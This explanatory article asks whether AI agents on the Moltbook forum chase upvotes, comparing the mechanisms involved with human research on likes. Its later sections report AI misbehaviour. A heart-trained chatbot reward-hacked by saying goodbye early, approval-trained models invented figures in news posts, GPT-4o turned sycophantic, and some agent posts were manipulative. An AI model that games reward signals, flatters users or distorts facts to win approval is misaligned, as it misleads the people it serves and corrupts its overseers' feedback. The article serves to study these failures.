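# Do AI agents seek attention on social platforms? Upvotes, engagement and the behaviour of agents in online forums

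## How do AI agents take part in a forum with votes?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks without a person typing each step. Since January 2026, such agents have been posting, commenting and voting on Moltbook, an online forum modelled on Reddit, where human users vote one another's posts up or down. Many people who watched Moltbook concluded that its agents write whatever wins votes, which is usually called attention-seeking. Applied to an agent, the term means that writing is chosen or favoured because it draws votes, comments or followers, whether or not it is true or useful. It does not imply that the agent has wishes or feelings.

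Whether votes affect what agents write depends mainly on what an agent can see of its own scores and how much information it keeps from one visit to the next.

### Language models, agents and the context window

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A company makes one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program is good at predicting how a passage of text continues. The training text includes many discussions from online forums. The company then trains the model further to give answers that people rate as helpful. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so two people talking to the same version are using identical weights, even if their conversations go very differently.

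The difference is in the context window, the text that a model can take in at one time: its instructions, the earlier messages, any documents, and whatever it has written so far. Text outside the window can affect the next word only if it has already changed the model's weights. So a model's behaviour can change either because someone retrains it or because the contents of the window change. Researchers call the second kind of change in-context adaptation.

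An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* (Cohney, 2026) describes the loop. The model writes a command, and the computer runs it and pastes the result back into the model's input. The model treats that result as if the user had typed it and writes the next command, and this continues until the task is finished. A command might edit a document or put a post on a website.

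Most of the early agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant by the developer Peter Steinberger that people install on their own machines. The owner sets up the agent in a few plain text files. One of them, SOUL.md, describes how the agent should behave and serves as its persona. An optional file, MEMORY.md, carries notes from one session to the next. None of the files requires the owner to say what kind of content the agent should prefer, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, so an agent may well join the forum with no stated interests.

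### Moltbook from its launch to late 2026

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 27 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted his own agent to do more than answer email, so he and the agent coded a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind." Three days after the launch, the homepage showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts, according to a screenshot in the programmer Simon Willison's *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2.8 million agents had registered within three weeks of the launch.

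Registrations are a poor guide to how many agents take part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) used the forum's public record up to 6 October 2026 and found 184,909 agents that had posted or commented. That is about 12% of the 1.5 million accounts that Moltbook reported at one stage, and under 7% of the higher figure. The paper also cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which traced the 1.5 million accounts to roughly 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Most active agents have posted but never commented. In the data collected to the end of July for *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026), 179,651 agents had written at least one post and only 45,507 had written a comment.

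Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying the forum. It hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr and did not disclose the price, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). OpenAI had hired Steinberger the month before. Meta said it was interested in identity. In a company post quoted by The Decoder, it praised a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners." The Decoder added that existing users could stay temporarily.

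Moltbook was still running in October, but with far fewer active agents. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than a factor of ten. By early October, only a few tens of new agents a day were making a first post or comment. Agents still wrote about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, and the forum's total had reached 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Everything on Moltbook appears under an agent's name, whereas consumer agents now also act through people's own accounts, which makes their writing hard to tell from their owners'.

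### One visit, step by step

An owner who wants an agent to join Moltbook sends it a link to a text file called skill.md. The agent reads the file, registers an account and sends back a link, and the owner then confirms the connection by posting on X. Willison noticed that the file also includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's list of periodic tasks, so nobody has to prompt it after that.

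*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happens next. OpenClaw has a timer that goes off every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the agent works through its list of tasks, which includes an entry for Moltbook. If enough time has passed since the last check (four hours in the first days, half an hour from 5 February), the agent follows the entry's instruction to fetch a file from Moltbook's server and do what it says. This heartbeat file is a checklist that Moltbook's operators write and can change at any time. They rewrote all of it around 1 March.

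The text of the checklist is now in the context window, along with whatever the owner wrote about the agent's character. Following the checklist, the agent requests the feed through the site's API, a set of commands that one program uses to request data or actions from another. The server returns a list of posts from Moltbook's topic communities, which are called submolts. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes the site's options for sorting a feed by *Hot*, *New* or *Top*, which are similar to Reddit's.

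The model then writes comments on one, several or none of the posts, and the software submits them. The agent may also write its own post, which needs a title, some text and the name of a submolt. It can vote with another command, although upvoting only became a step in the checklist in about 1 March. Then it notes the time of the visit and stops.

An agent keeps very little after a run ends. Its weights have not changed, and the feed it read is no longer in its context window. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, which is a little too strong for agents whose owners keep a memory file. But *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* reports that such a file typically leaves out the full history of what an agent has read, because the context window has no room for it. An agent that posted about its own nature on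 Monday may start on Tuesday with no record of the post or of how it was received.

### What a vote does

Any agent can vote a post or comment up or down. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and an account's karma is the running total of approval for everything it has written. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls these two numbers the forum's "social reward system". In machine learning, a reward is a number that a training procedure uses to change a model's weights. An upvote on Moltbook adds one to a figure in a database and does not change any weights. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that it brings no payment or token either.

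The one certain effect of a vote is on the feed. When the site ranks posts by score, a post with more votes appears higher and more agents fetch it, so it enters more context windows and has more chances of getting a reply or another vote. This changes what other agents read, but the behaviour of the post's author may not change at all.

A vote can affect the agent that wrote a post only if the vote count enters the text that the agent's model reads. Di Ciocco and colleagues collected posts through the API, and the records included upvotes, downvotes and score. Agents use the same public interface, so an agent that reads the feed can receive the vote counts of every post in it. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that a program can get karma and follower counts only by looking up an account by name. To learn how its own last post did, an agent would have to look the post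 up, come across it again in the feed, or follow a checklist that brings it back. Since the redesign of about 1 March, the checklist has partly done this by telling agents to deal first with activity on their own posts.

In the first 40 days, more than half of all posts and 97% of comments received no upvotes.

### The claim

The popular claim is that agents in a shared forum converge on themes that win attention, such as identity, consciousness and conflict, because votes reward them. In a research version of this claim, Feng and colleagues write in their summary that agents "respond strongly to social rewards". They report that agents post more after their most upvoted post, and that these later posts match their declared personas less closely. Similar complaints circulate on the forum itself. Chen and colleagues quote a widely shared post with 728 upvotes, titled "Moltbook is Broken (And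 We're Pretending It's Not)", claiming that the site rewards "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability."

Agents often write about consciousness and identity, but most of what they write is about other things. Willison found plenty of agents "pondering consciousness and identity" in the first week, and Cohney called this "consciousness-posting". *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared Moltbook threads with human ones on Reddit in the same broad subject areas and found that the agents often turned the discussion to AI identity or meaning. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted about 2.5 million posts and comments by topic. Identity, memory and consciousness formed the largest category, at 22.5%, followed closely by technical talk at 20.7%.

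Conflict fits this pattern much less well. Moltbook has a good deal of provocation but hardly any quarrelling. The same comparison with Reddit found that toxic language was less common on Moltbook, and Zerhoudi and colleagues classed only 0.01% of the relations between comments and posts as disagreement. They did label 17% of items manipulative, a category that includes flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric.

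*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on Moltbook repeat themselves more over time, while their writing grows more like that of other agents only slowly. The researchers studied about 30,000 agents that posted regularly. They turned each post or comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how far apart any two were, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated posts by different Reddit users score about 0.89. Within one week, a typical Reddit user's posts and comments were 0.79 apart on average, compared with 0.49 for a Moltbook agent. The agents' figure fell by a further 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. The distance between an agent's writing and that of its nearest neighbours on the forum shrank by only 0.0024 a week, and this estimate became uncertain when the researchers compared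 older and newer agents within the same week.

None of these measurements involves votes. Lai and colleagues also cite laboratory work in which groups of language models drifted towards the same output through interaction alone. At least five different processes could fill a forum with the same posts, so the hard part of the claim is establishing the cause.

### Five routes to the same posts

The most direct way for votes to change an agent's behaviour is through training. Someone collects the votes and adjusts a model's weights to make text like the posts that scored well more likely, and the model then writes that way wherever people use it. Moltbook has no mechanism for this, since the companies that make models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini control the weights. But those companies do train their models on human ratings before release, so a model could already tend to please an audience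 before it joins the forum.

An agent can adapt to visible scores in context, without any training. It reads which posts did well, perhaps including its own, and the next thing it writes resembles them. This requires the scores and the posts that earned them to be in the context window together. For the effect to build up over weeks, they must also persist between visits.

Ranking posts by votes can make a forum seem to change even when its agents write the same things as before. Suppose agents keep posting the same mix of technical notes, greetings and musings about consciousness, but votes move the musings to the top. A visitor who reads only the first page will then see a forum that seems to be mostly about consciousness.

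Agents can imitate human internet writing without votes. They mimic the forums in their training data, as Fortune's February report put it, and a page laid out like Reddit leads them to write the way people do on Reddit. The blogger Scott Alexander called this an implicit prompt. In *Moltbook*, an essay on the forum's first weekend, he looked for the limits of this effect on copycat sites. Agents on a parody of 4chan, a notoriously abusive board, used its quotation style correctly but were not especially offensive.

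The last route is direction by instructions or people. The checklist may include an instruction to write a certain kind of post, an owner may write a persona that produces one, or a person may submit the post by hand, which Cohney notes is easy to do. The owner may also be the one who wants votes. One man whom Lai and colleagues interviewed "didn't really care too much about what it was saying" so long as his agent earned karma and nobody flagged it as spam.

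Hiding the votes would help to separate these routes, but it matters how the site does it. The site could hide the numbers from agents and still use them to rank the feed, or it could remove votes entirely and list posts by time.

| Route | Agents cannot see votes, but the feed still ranks by them | No votes, and the feed runs in order of time |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval | No change, because the habit is in the weights | No change until someone retrains the model |
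| In-context adaptation to scores | Attention-seeking fades once old scores, and notes about them, have left the context window | The same |
| Selection by the feed | Agents write as before, and the first page stays skewed | Agents write as before, and the first page looks like the rest of the forum |
| Imitation of human writing | No change | No change |
| Direction by instructions or people | No change, since owners can still see the votes and steer by them | Owners who steer for karma lose their guide, but written personas and checklists work as before |

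The agent itself optimises only through training on approval and in-context adaptation to scores, where its own writing changes because of the score. In selection, the ranking rule sorts the posts. Imitation doesn't involve a score, and when an owner steers the agent for karma, the owner is optimising.

The routes can also combine in a way that is easy to mistake for vote-chasing. A ranked feed fills the context window with highly upvoted posts, and a language model tends to imitate the text in its context. Agents could therefore drift towards popular themes even if every vote count were hidden. This drift would continue under the change in the middle column of the table but stop under the change in the right column, so an experiment that only hid the vote counts would not detect it.

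No one has run either experiment on Moltbook itself, so researchers mostly work from the public record of posts and scores. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) observes that public traces alone do not show how far an agent's actions come from its own decision-making and how far from a user's prompts. If an agent shifts towards whatever earned it karma last week, researchers cannot tell from the record whether the agent adapted on its own or its owner read the scores and edited SOUL.md.

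## How do likes change what people post, and does the same account fit agents?

The idea that votes turn agents into attention-seekers is based on a familiar account of people, in which likes are rewards and people go on doing whatever earned them. In this process, which psychologists call reinforcement learning or reward learning, an action becomes more common when it turns out better than expected and less common when it turns out worse. Studies of human users give fairly good evidence that likes make people post more often. The evidence that likes change what people write is much weaker, and some findings contradict it.

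### Likes and how often people post

The most precise version of the account concerns when people post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three discussion forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. In their model, a person waits for some time, posts a picture, sees how many likes it gets and adjusts the next wait. Posting frequently takes effort, but waiting longer means missing the likes that another post would have brought.

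After each post, the model calculates how far the result was above or below what the person could expect:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄ × τ

R is the number of likes, τ is the wait, C is the effort that posting costs this person, and R̄ is a running estimate of the average reward per unit of time, after costs. C/τ is large when the wait is short, so it penalises rapid posting. R̄ × τ is the reward that the person would normally have collected over a wait of that length. The model then updates two numbers:

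P(next) = P + α × (τ − τ(previous)) × δ

R̄(next) = R̄ + α × δ

P governs the average length of the next wait, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose R̄ is 3 likes a day and C is 2. Someone posts after waiting two days, one day less than the previous wait, and gets 10 likes. Then δ = 10 − 1 − 6 = 3. The shorter wait went better than expected, so with α = 0.1, P falls by 0.3 and R̄ rises to 3.3, and both changes make the next wait shorter on average. With only 5 likes, δ would have been −2 and P would have risen by 0.2. Each actual wait is drawn at random around the average, so the simulated person keeps trying shorter and longer gaps.

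This model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a rival model in which likes make no difference and each person has a fixed average wait between posts. Instagram users waited about 18% less, or roughly eight hours, when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%. To check that likes were the cause, the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. The researchers gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce. The model covers the timing of posts but not their content.

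In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. In 2022 they gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and analysed 22,856 users. Over the next four weeks, 28.8% of users given an extra upvote asked another question, against 27.1% of the control group, and 18.4% answered someone else's question, against 16.3%. A second upvote made no measurable difference. The experiment lost more control users than upvoted ones, mainly because people deleted their questions. Under the worst assumptions about the missing users, the combined effects on asking and answering could each disappear, although the effects of a single upvote would remain.

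An upvote on Stack Overflow also moves a question up the rankings, where more people see it and may answer it. Wachs and colleagues estimated that this extra visibility could explain at most about 20% of the rise in asking, but up to about 65% of the rise in answering. So some of what looks like learning from votes may be a response to getting help. The rest also combines several effects, since each upvote brings a notification and ten reputation points, which increased the median user's reputation in the study by 67%.

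Sudden popularity has a larger effect. Srinivasan (2023) studied people whose posts went viral, using two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok, and found that they more than doubled their output for a month. Munger's *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards* gives the estimate as 183% more posts a day. It also cites a finding that three added comments led Reddit users to write 15% more posts.

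### Likes and what people write

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked whether feedback changes what people post. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and trained a classifier to detect moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When a person's outraged tweets drew twice their usual likes and shares, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer.

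Tweet histories cannot establish cause, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network and then made 30 choices between an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants chose them more often as the trials went on. In the second experiment, one group earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. But the researchers had told participants to maximise their likes, so the experiments show that people can learn from likes when they are trying to earn them, not how much they do so unprompted.

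If people repeat what earned approval, their later posts should resemble their successful ones. Burtch and colleagues (2022), cited by Wachs and colleagues, found this in an experiment where they gave Reddit users Gold, an award that cost the giver money. Recipients posted more, and their new posts became more like the ones that had won the award.

Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, found no such movement in a much larger sample. Using 11 million Reddit posts from 2020, they compared users whose post had scored in the top quarter for its community that month with similar users whose post had scored in the bottom half. Over the next two weeks, the highly upvoted users posted 2.24% more a day than they otherwise would have, and moderators removed their posts slightly less often. Their later posts also scored 57% higher. The text of those posts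 was 0.34% further from the upvoted post, and users who had received Gold showed no significant change. These effects were small compared with the ordinary variation between users. Lambert and colleagues add that they could not tell whether users had seen the feedback, which would make their estimates conservative.

The jump in scores does not necessarily mean that people wrote better. *The Language of Approval* (2025), which also studies feedback on Reddit, treats a score as a sign of a community's approval, not a guarantee of accuracy or quality. Upvotes also attract more upvotes, as Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor showed in an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, and the researchers altered ratings at random. MIT News reported that when they raised a comment's rating, the next viewer was 32% more likely to vote it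 up, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. When they lowered a rating, later voters tended to correct it. Raised ratings attracted further upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, attributes at least part of the effect to changes of opinion, because the same groups of voters gave a larger share of upvotes when the starting rating was higher. The experiment measured voters, not authors, so it cannot show whether votes change what people write. But it does show that scores depend partly on luck, which makes them an unreliable guide for authors who want to learn from them.

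### Studies that found little change, or the opposite

Reward learning predicts that people will stop posting what gets a poor response. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, matched pairs of users with similar histories and posts of similar quality, where the community had rated one post well and the other badly. Users whose posts were rated badly went on to write worse posts. Good ratings had no consistent effect.

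Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, examined 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network used mainly by American conservatives. When a hateful post got more upvotes than its author usually received, the author's next post was slightly less likely to contain hate speech. But getting more upvotes on hateful posts in one week was associated with more hate speech the next week. Posts showed no such link over a month or longer, and for comments the link reversed after three months. Markowitz and Taylor suggest that upvotes arrive slowly, so people may post again before seeing them. They also cite a study of Gab, a similar network, which found no link between the likes on a hateful post and the toxicity of what its author wrote next.

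The most recent field experiment found that awards had almost no effect on what people posted. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) gave visible awards to fairly inexperienced Reddit users between April 2025 and January 2026. It randomly assigned 2,442 posts and comments to nine conditions, including a control group that got no award. Each award came from an apparent human or an obvious bot, with a message that praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. Over the next 12 hours, no kind of award increased the number or length of people's contributions, and the content hardly changed. People who got a lottery award from a bot wrote less than the control group.

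That last result may be chance, since the researchers compared many groups without correcting for the number of tests. They also warn that the experiment may have been too small to detect weak effects. Reddit had rebuilt its award system since the experiment by Burtch and colleagues, so awards may have meant less to users. Even so, the best-supported effect of likes on human writing is a shift of a few per cent. Votes could transform what agents write only if their effect were far stronger than the one these studies found in ordinary human users.

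### Four conditions for learning from a score

People can learn from likes only if they see the score, value it, remember it until their next post, and are able to write something different. Users of a typical site meet all four conditions without any special arrangement, though each can fail. The Parler result may reflect people posting before they had seen their upvotes, and an award from a bot's lottery may be worth little to the person who gets it.

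An agent sees its score only sometimes. Stack Overflow displays the vote count beside every post and notifies the author, whereas a Moltbook agent has to request the count. Even when the checklist prompts an agent to look at activity on its own posts, that activity may be a reply with no score attached. An agent that returns after half an hour may also find that its post has not had time to collect votes, just as on Parler. Chen and colleagues describe a karma leaderboard on the homepage, but an agent using the API doesn't need to load that page.

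Nothing in an agent's design makes it value an upvote. Lindström and colleagues review brain-imaging studies that find people process likes much as they process other rewards, such as food or money. A deployed language model has no corresponding quantity that rises when it receives a vote. Chen and colleagues compare Moltbook agents to software developers who take part in Stack Overflow alongside their jobs, because the agents also work as assistants and coding tools. But reputation on Stack Overflow unlocks privileges and can impress an employer, while karma does neither for an agent that works as an email assistant.

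An agent can still act as if it valued votes. Its owner may tell it to earn karma, or training on human ratings may have made it tend to write what an audience likes. An agent told to earn karma is in much the same position as the participants in Brady's experiments, who were told to maximise likes. If it then chose popular posts, that would show that it can follow the instruction, but not that agents seek votes when nobody has asked them to.

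Learning from likes also requires memory, which agents have only sometimes. The model of Lindström and colleagues requires little of it, because it calculates the next wait from just three stored values: P, R̄ and the length of the previous wait. An agent could keep these in a memory file, but something would have to make it write them down and read them again at the next visit. It could instead retrieve its old posts and their scores from the forum, which keeps a more exact record than most people could remember. Without a record, the agent loses what it learned, whereas a person who forgets the exact number of likes may still keep a habit that the likes produced.

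The ability to write something different is the only condition an agent meets by design. A language model can change its subject, tone or opinion as soon as the text in its context window changes, without practising a new style first. However, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no systematic shift in agents' writing after feedback on Moltbook, and suggested that the underlying model or the initial prompt kept it stable.

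Owners set up their agents differently, so all four conditions can hold for one agent and fail for another that runs on the same model.

### Similar incentives, different mechanisms

People and agents face similar incentives on a ranked forum, where votes bring readers and further votes. These incentives can make writing worse. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) asked people to summarise research articles. Those rewarded for clicks or for writing summaries likely to go viral included less accurate information than those rewarded for informing readers.

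On Reddit, the same person usually gets the votes and writes the next post. On Moltbook, an owner who steers an agent to earn karma can meet all four conditions, so reward learning could take place entirely in the owner.

The mechanism fits agents less well. The effect with the best evidence in people, that likes shorten the wait between posts, is among the hardest to carry over, because a timer decides when most agents visit the forum. An agent can decline to post on a visit, so votes could still affect how much it posts within the limits of the schedule. When Moltbook shortened the interval between checks in early February, agents could post more often whether or not anyone had upvoted them. Someone who fitted the Lindström model to that period could easily mistake the effect of the new schedule for a response to karma.

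A closer human parallel is what Brady and colleagues call norm learning, in which people copy what seems normal in their network. After reading 12 tweets but before receiving any likes, participants with a mostly outraged feed tended to choose an outraged tweet, while those with a neutral feed tended to choose a neutral one. Participants with the outraged feed also relied less on likes afterwards. An agent can imitate the posts in its feed in a similar way, without a score of its own or any memory of earlier visits. The outraged tweets in the experiment displayed more likes than the neutral ones, so participants may have copied what was popular as well as what was common. An agent could do the same if its feed includes vote counts.

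An agent's training, which happens before it joins a forum, is the part of its history that most resembles human reward learning. The Lindström model belongs to a family of procedures called policy gradients, which adjust behaviour in the direction that earned more reward. Developers use procedures from the same family to train language models. The effect stays in the trained model's weights and doesn't depend on the model seeing, valuing or remembering a score later.

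## What does a model learn when it is trained on an audience's approval?

A language model trained on an audience's approval learns to produce whatever features distinguish approved text from the rest. In most experiments so far, the clearest change was a more cheerful, excited or combative tone. Some models also learned tricks that have little to do with quality, such as saying goodbye early. This training may also make models less accurate, but the evidence is weaker than the best-known figure suggests.

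### Training on simulated readers

The 188.6% rise in disinformation comes from *Moloch's Bargain*, in which El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are both small, with about eight billion weights each. El and Zou use "Moloch's bargain" to mean competitive success achieved by giving up honesty or safety.

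The social media task used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each training article, the model wrote two posts, with reasoning before each. The prompt told the model to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts", so even the untrained models were trying to win likes.

Twenty simulated readers then compared the two posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all of them, using a different short biography for each. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and another was the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each reader wrote some thoughts about the posts and chose one to "like". The readers saw only the posts, so they could not check them against the article.

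In the simpler of El and Zou's two methods, rejection fine-tuning, the developer keeps the post that most readers chose, discards the other, and trains the model on the winner. The training minimises this quantity, called a loss:

L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m | a)]

Here a is the article, m is the winning post together with the reasoning that led to it, and θ stands for the model's weights. π_θ(m | a) is the probability that a model with those weights would write m when given a, and E is an average over the training articles. The logarithm rises with the probability, so minimising the loss makes the winning posts more likely. A post that won by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that won by 20 to 0. The formula has no term for accuracy, so if a winning post contains an invented detail, training makes that detail more likely along with everything else in the post.

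The other method, text feedback, also uses the readers' reasons:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ × E[Σ log π_θ(t_i | a, m₁, m₂)]

The sum runs over the 20 readers, t_i is what reader i wrote, and m₁ and m₂ are the two posts. The model is now trained, with the same weights, both to write the winning post and to predict what each reader said about both posts, including the readers who were outvoted. λ sets how much the predictions count, and El and Zou set it to 1. A reader's comments can show which part of a post worked, which can't be learned from a choice between two whole posts.

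El and Zou then compared posts by the trained and untrained models on the test articles. Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 55.4% of the time with rejection fine-tuning and 57.5% of the time with text feedback. Llama's figures were 52.8% and 52.4%. The "7.5% engagement boost" in the paper's summary is the difference between Qwen's 57.5% and the 50% expected by chance.

### Did the posts become less accurate?

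To measure disinformation, El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether each post contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the article. They also repeated the experiment with a different set of simulated readers, whom they described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the percentage of posts that GPT-4o flagged.

| Model | Simulated readers | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
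|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

The 188.6% increase was for Qwen with text feedback and readers with biographies. Its rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The percentage increase is large because the starting rate was low. In the same setting, Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to 57. Qwen's rate after training was still lower than Llama's before training.

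El and Zou also give an average rise of 71.1% across both models and both methods. That figure averages the relative changes, so Qwen's large percentage increases outweigh Llama's decreases. Averaging the rates themselves gives a much smaller change. With text feedback, the mean for the two models rose from 4.7% to 5.2% of posts.

The untrained models' scores give a rough idea of how much these rates vary by chance. The readers had no part in writing the untrained models' posts, so each model should have scored about the same in both versions of the experiment. But Qwen scored 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other, while Llama scored 7.78% and 5.86%. So differences of one or two percentage points can arise without any training. Qwen's rise with text feedback is the only change in the table that is larger than that with both sets of readers. El and Zou repeated the judging three times and report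 how much the results varied, but that does not show how much retraining the models would change the results.

The measure is also narrow. In one of El and Zou's examples, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the model trained with text feedback put the number at 80. That is a serious error in a news post, but a question about numbers would miss an invented quotation and might flag a harmless calculation. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 posts they checked for disinformation, a sample too small to give a reliable error rate.

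A separate check covered posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour. With text feedback and the biographical readers, both models produced only three or four more such posts per 1,024 than before. With the demographic readers, such posts became slightly less common on average across models and methods.

The most consistent result came from the election task, where the models wrote short campaign speeches. GPT-4o checked the speeches for charged populist phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". These phrases became more common after training for both models, with both methods and both sets of voters. Qwen's rate rose from 26.7% to about 30% with the biographical voters. It makes sense that training on readers' choices would affect populist language more consistently than invented numbers, since readers can see populist language in a speech but can't tell an invented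 number from a real one without the source.

El and Zou tested the trained models' appeal on people only once, in the sales task. Participants saw 49 pairs of product descriptions, each with one version written by Llama before training and one written after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is good evidence that what the model learned from simulated customers also appealed to real ones. It doesn't show that real readers would reward invented news, because, as El and Zou point out, real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise a fabrication.

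It is also unclear how far the results apply to more capable models. El and Zou trained GPT-4o-mini in the same way, so the same model wrote the posts and simulated the readers. With the biographical readers, its posts won 51.7% of comparisons after rejection fine-tuning and 49.0% after text feedback, so it gained little or nothing.

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, included the paper by El and Zou in its 2026 programme. Independent replications are hard to find. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, describes the paper as welcome work on a neglected problem, the harmful effects of AI agents learning from their social interactions.

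### Training on the reactions of real users

Companies with popular chatbots can train models on real users' reactions instead of simulating an audience. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Llama on "love" reactions, the heart emojis that people can add to messages from Meta's chatbot. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

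Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the researchers first trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. They trained it on a million examples from real conversations, with extra hearted messages included to bring their share to 10%. They then had Llama write four responses to each prompt and trained it on the one that a reward model scored highest. This is close to rejection fine-tuning, but it selects responses by predicted reaction instead of majority vote.

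Unlike El and Zou, the team at Meta also trained for other goals. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety, both based on the judgements of trained annotators. They fixed the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3, and compared three weights on hearts. Each version of the model then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
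|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is well established, though it amounts to only about 280 more hearts per million messages. The 9.7% figure is less certain, with a plausible range from under 1% to nearly 19%. When tested on prompts designed to provoke a violation, both versions trained on hearts broke safety rules about 12.7% of the time, slightly more than the 11.4% for the version trained without them.

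The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation.

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. In one example, a user said hello, and the response that scored higher for hearts said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn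 when a user typed gibberish.

A model trained on approval may discourage conversation. On a forum, training on upvotes could produce agreeable posts that give nobody a reason to reply, while training on the number of comments might favour questions or provocation. Upvotes and comments both count as "engagement", so predictions about attention-seeking depend on which one a developer uses for training.

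Hearts were also a poor guide to accuracy. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model was bad at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Training on hearts would therefore have done little to prevent factual errors, though it didn't necessarily cause more of them.

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

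The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

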